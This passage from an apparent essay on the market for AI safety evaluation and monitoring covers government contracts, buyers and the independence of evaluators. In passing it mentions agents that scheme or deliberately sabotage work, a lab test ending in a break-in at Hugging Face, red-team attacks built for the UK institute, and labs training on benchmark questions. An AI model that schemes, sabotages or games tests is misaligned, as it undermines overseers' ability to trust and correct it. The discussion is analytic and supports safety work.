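| Pattern Labs | September 2024 | £459,875 | 6 months, or 9 if extended | 15 weeks |
| Faculty | November 2024 | £298,630 | 4.5 months | 8 weeks |
| Rethink Priorities UK | July 2025 | £5 million | Not in the notice | Not in the notice |

The figures for Pattern Labs come from two notices on the government's Contracts Finder (2024), and those for Gray Swan come from a notice by the science department, DSIT (2024). Faculty, which later became part of Accenture, appears in DSIT's *AISI Safeguard Surveys Partner* (2024).

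These sums are useful to a small firm, but they are not large. Larkfield, the invented firm with twelve employees, spends about $333,000 a year per employee. At that rate, the larger Pattern Labs contract, worth roughly $600,000, would cover the cost of two or three employees for nine months.

Under that contract, Pattern Labs had to develop new attacks on AI models and defences against those attacks, and compile requests that a model should refuse. Its team met one of the institute's researchers every week. The targets included the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and Meta's Llama 2, according to PublicTechnology. The institute had no model to sell, so it wanted the attacks to succeed, whereas a lab about to launch a model might have hoped they would fail.

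The government also justified giving Pattern Labs work without competition by saying that "owing to technical reasons" no one else could supply it, according to Find a Tender. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the testing startup Andon Labs, advises safety founders to "charge more" because, as he explains in *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, their customers are often researchers and government staff with nowhere else to go. But this advantage depends on the job. The £5 million contract was broader, covering hacking and autonomous AI. The institute received 18 bids for it, 13 of them from small and medium-sized firms, according to Find a Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

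The European Union took longer. Bids for its €9.08 million programme of technical help with AI safety were due on August 25, 2025 (BABL AI, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, 2025). More than five months later, the nonprofit SecureBio announced that it was in the group that won the work on biological, chemical and similar threats, which it called its second major government contract (SecureBio, 2026). *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* puts that part at about €1.8 million. At least five organisations share it, and an equal split among five would give each about €360,000.

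Governments can also change what they want to buy. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on security, including national security, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025). This probably suited Pattern Labs, which tests the hacking abilities of AI models, but a firm that had hired staff to measure bias for the institute might have had to find them other work.

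Work done for governments isn't always made public, either. The institute hired Gray Swan to build hacking exercises that it would keep private, which makes sense because developers could train models on published ones. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that some work on dangerous weapons needs classified information. A firm that does such work may be able to share all its findings with its customer but publish almost none of them.

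### How the buyers compare

The prices deployers pay are harder to find than those governments pay, and sales can be slow. The startup Ocarina spent four months trying to sell safety testing for agents. Developers nodded when its founder described the problem but never asked when the product would be ready, according to Ocarina's *Why agent safety testing is hard to sell* (2026).

| | Frontier labs | Deployers | Governments |
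|---|---|---|---|
| Contract size | Rarely public | Free versions up to negotiated contracts; Watcher's monitoring adds 3–5% to an agent's cost | £293,151 to £5 million in the British examples |
| Number of buyers | A handful; five have cited Vals | Thousands of companies | A few institutes and agencies |
| Length of sale | Rarely public, though a test may last only days | Minutes for a free tool; no sale after four months for Ocarina | 7 to 15 weeks after bids closed in Britain, over five months in the EU |
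| What the buyer wants found | Dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, ideally before release | Leaks, deleted data and costly mistakes | New attacks and evidence of serious risks |
| What the firm may publish | Usually what the lab approves | Usually general research, not a customer's own failures | What the agency allows; the contract's value is public |
| How easily the buyer builds its own | Easily; labs ran 68% of the evaluations in their system cards | Easily for strong engineering teams; others can use tools bundled with their AI platform | With difficulty for specialised tests |

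### Where the danger is and who will pay

The strongest reason to sell to labs is that some of the worst harm could happen before any deployer has the model. Axios quoted Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as writing that a "smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already". The break-in at Hugging Face came from a lab's own test, so a monitor at a deployer such as a bank could not have prevented it.

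Labs also have less incentive to buy safety work than the danger would suggest. Harmony Intelligence, a four-person evaluator, spent its first year on projects for two leading labs, a government and a grant maker. In the talk *Third-Party Evals*, its chief executive said it was a big issue that evaluations were voluntary, because labs have too little incentive to prioritize them. A firm that sells only to labs depends on them continuing to buy a service that can delay their products.

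Hobbhahn nevertheless argues in *The case for AGI safety products* that selling to deployers can make advanced AI safer. He writes that a company trying to stop its agents from leaking secrets needs much the same monitoring methods as a lab worried about an agent that schemes against it. Access controls that keep out human intruders would also restrict a misaligned model. He adds that customers provide data about real failures that researchers would struggle to get, and that the market could become very large, as IT security did.

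He also warns that a company can get "pulled sideways" from the main problem towards short-term profit. This could happen without anyone abandoning the mission. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops an agent in one session out of 100, while an agent deliberately sabotages its work in one session out of 100,000. A customer that runs 1,000 sessions a month will have ten wrong stops a month, but one sabotage about every eight years. When the contract comes up for renewal, the customer will complain about the wrong stops, so the vendor's engineers will spend their time on those, even if the founders started the company to catch sabotage.

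But with 500 such customers, the vendor would have about five cases of sabotage a month to study, if it could recognise them and its contracts let it use the data. A small nonprofit without a product would probably come across fewer. So the product could help with the rarest and most serious failures if someone at the company had time to study them, as Apollo's separate research team might.

Geoff Ralston, who favours using markets to make AI safer, concedes in Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* that profit alone probably won't solve the most serious dangers, including misaligned systems that threaten humanity. No single deployer would suffer all the harm from such a disaster, so none has a reason to pay the full value of preventing it.

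Ocarina's founder reports the same problem on a smaller scale, calling safety testing "a vitamin" because prospective customers can't put a dollar value on the failures it prevents. Investors told the founder the idea was "more of a feature than a product". The founder still expects demand to come once failures cost more.

Apollo tried to protect itself from investors' priorities with its legal form and independent board seats. Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, is a public benefit corporation. Someone at Fulcrum commented under a longer version of Hobbhahn's essay *The case for AGI safety products* that no investor seemed to care about this status when the company raised its first money. That makes the status easy to adopt, but investors may care more once the public purpose makes a company lose a large contract.

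### Do evaluation startups fail?

In *Why eval startups fail* (May 2025), Thomas Liao writes that he has watched startups try to sell evaluations to developers in every wave of generative AI, but hasn't seen any succeed "outside the safety evals niche". He gives several reasons. People who can design good tests can earn more by helping to train models. For example, three researchers left the research organisation Epoch AI to start a company that makes training tools. Customers are also scarce, because a team skilled enough to build on a lab's API can usually test the models itself. Labs also try hard to score well on any popular test, sometimes by training on its questions, until the score no longer means much.

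Startups such as Patronus and Braintrust attracted investors, but Muppidi's *Revenue Lags at AI Evaluation Startups* reports sales data showing that companies had been relatively slow to buy evaluation software. Sacra's *Product Bundling Shrinks Standalone Evals* describes how labs and cloud companies have also added testing tools to their own platforms, leaving independent vendors to compete for customers that use several models or have unusually difficult cases. OpenAI is now closing its Evals product, one of Sacra's examples, but is sending users to Promptfoo, which it also owns.

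Vals' growth is the best evidence against Liao's argument. Vals uses private questions and retires old tests, which makes it harder for labs to train for the test. Vals Smith, which lets a company build a coding test from its own code, may also suit teams that could write their own tests but don't have the time. None of this disproves the argument yet, because a year of fast growth and a large valuation don't show that the business will last. Promptfoo was popular too, and its founders sold it eight months after raising $18.4 million.

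Safety evaluation may be an exception because its buyers need an independent assessment, which they can't produce themselves. A software company that wants to know which model writes better code can run its own test, which is as good as an outsider's and probably better. But a lab's own safety test won't persuade sceptics, however good it is. An outside evaluator loses this advantage if it seems to depend on the lab, so it has a commercial reason to find other customers even when the labs pay well.

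### Whether deployers free a firm from the labs

A startup that sells to deployers still depends on the labs, because they make the products it works with. Apollo has to keep Watcher working whenever Anthropic or OpenAI changes its coding agent, and if auto mode became good enough, some customers would have no reason to keep Watcher. Apollo reduces its reliance on the two labs by providing a development kit for connecting other agents, including ones that don't write code.

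A monitor also needs a model to do the scoring, which can leave the vendor exposed if a lab raises its prices or retires the model. This risk is probably easier to avoid, since Apollo has tested 16 language models as monitors of coding agents and knows how each performs.

Suppose Larkfield gives up its lab contract and sells a monitor to 80 companies, each paying $50,000 a year, a total of $4 million. Each customer provides only 1.25% of its revenue, so the usual measure of customer concentration would show almost no risk. But 60 of the companies use Claude Code, and when Anthropic improves its built-in monitor, 30 of them leave. Larkfield loses $1.5 million, or 37.5% of its revenue, because of a decision by a company that no longer pays it anything.

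This is still a better position for a firm that wants to publish bad news. When the lab was Larkfield's customer, it could end the contract the week after a harsh report. Now its main way to hurt Larkfield is to improve a product for all its users, which it would probably do anyway. Customers would leave gradually as their contracts expired, giving Larkfield time to cut costs or support other agents. The lab could still suspend Larkfield's account, but that would be more visible because 60 companies could notice that their monitor had stopped working.

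Vals depends on the labs even less. It can produce results within hours of getting a model, according to Li and colleagues, so a lab that refused it early access would delay its scores only until the public release. But to test a closed model, Vals has to send its private questions to the lab's servers, which is partly why it limits the number of runs. METR, by contrast, needs a lab's agreement to study a model that the lab uses only internally.

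Apollo works with both labs and companies that deploy AI. Watcher's customers can pay for Apollo's engineers whatever OpenAI thinks of its reports, but they can't give Apollo access to a lab's training runs. Governments may be able to help more with access. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can appoint outside experts to do so. A firm hired that way would have a customer with the legal power to get it access to the model, though so far the EU's contracts are small and firms have to wait months for them.
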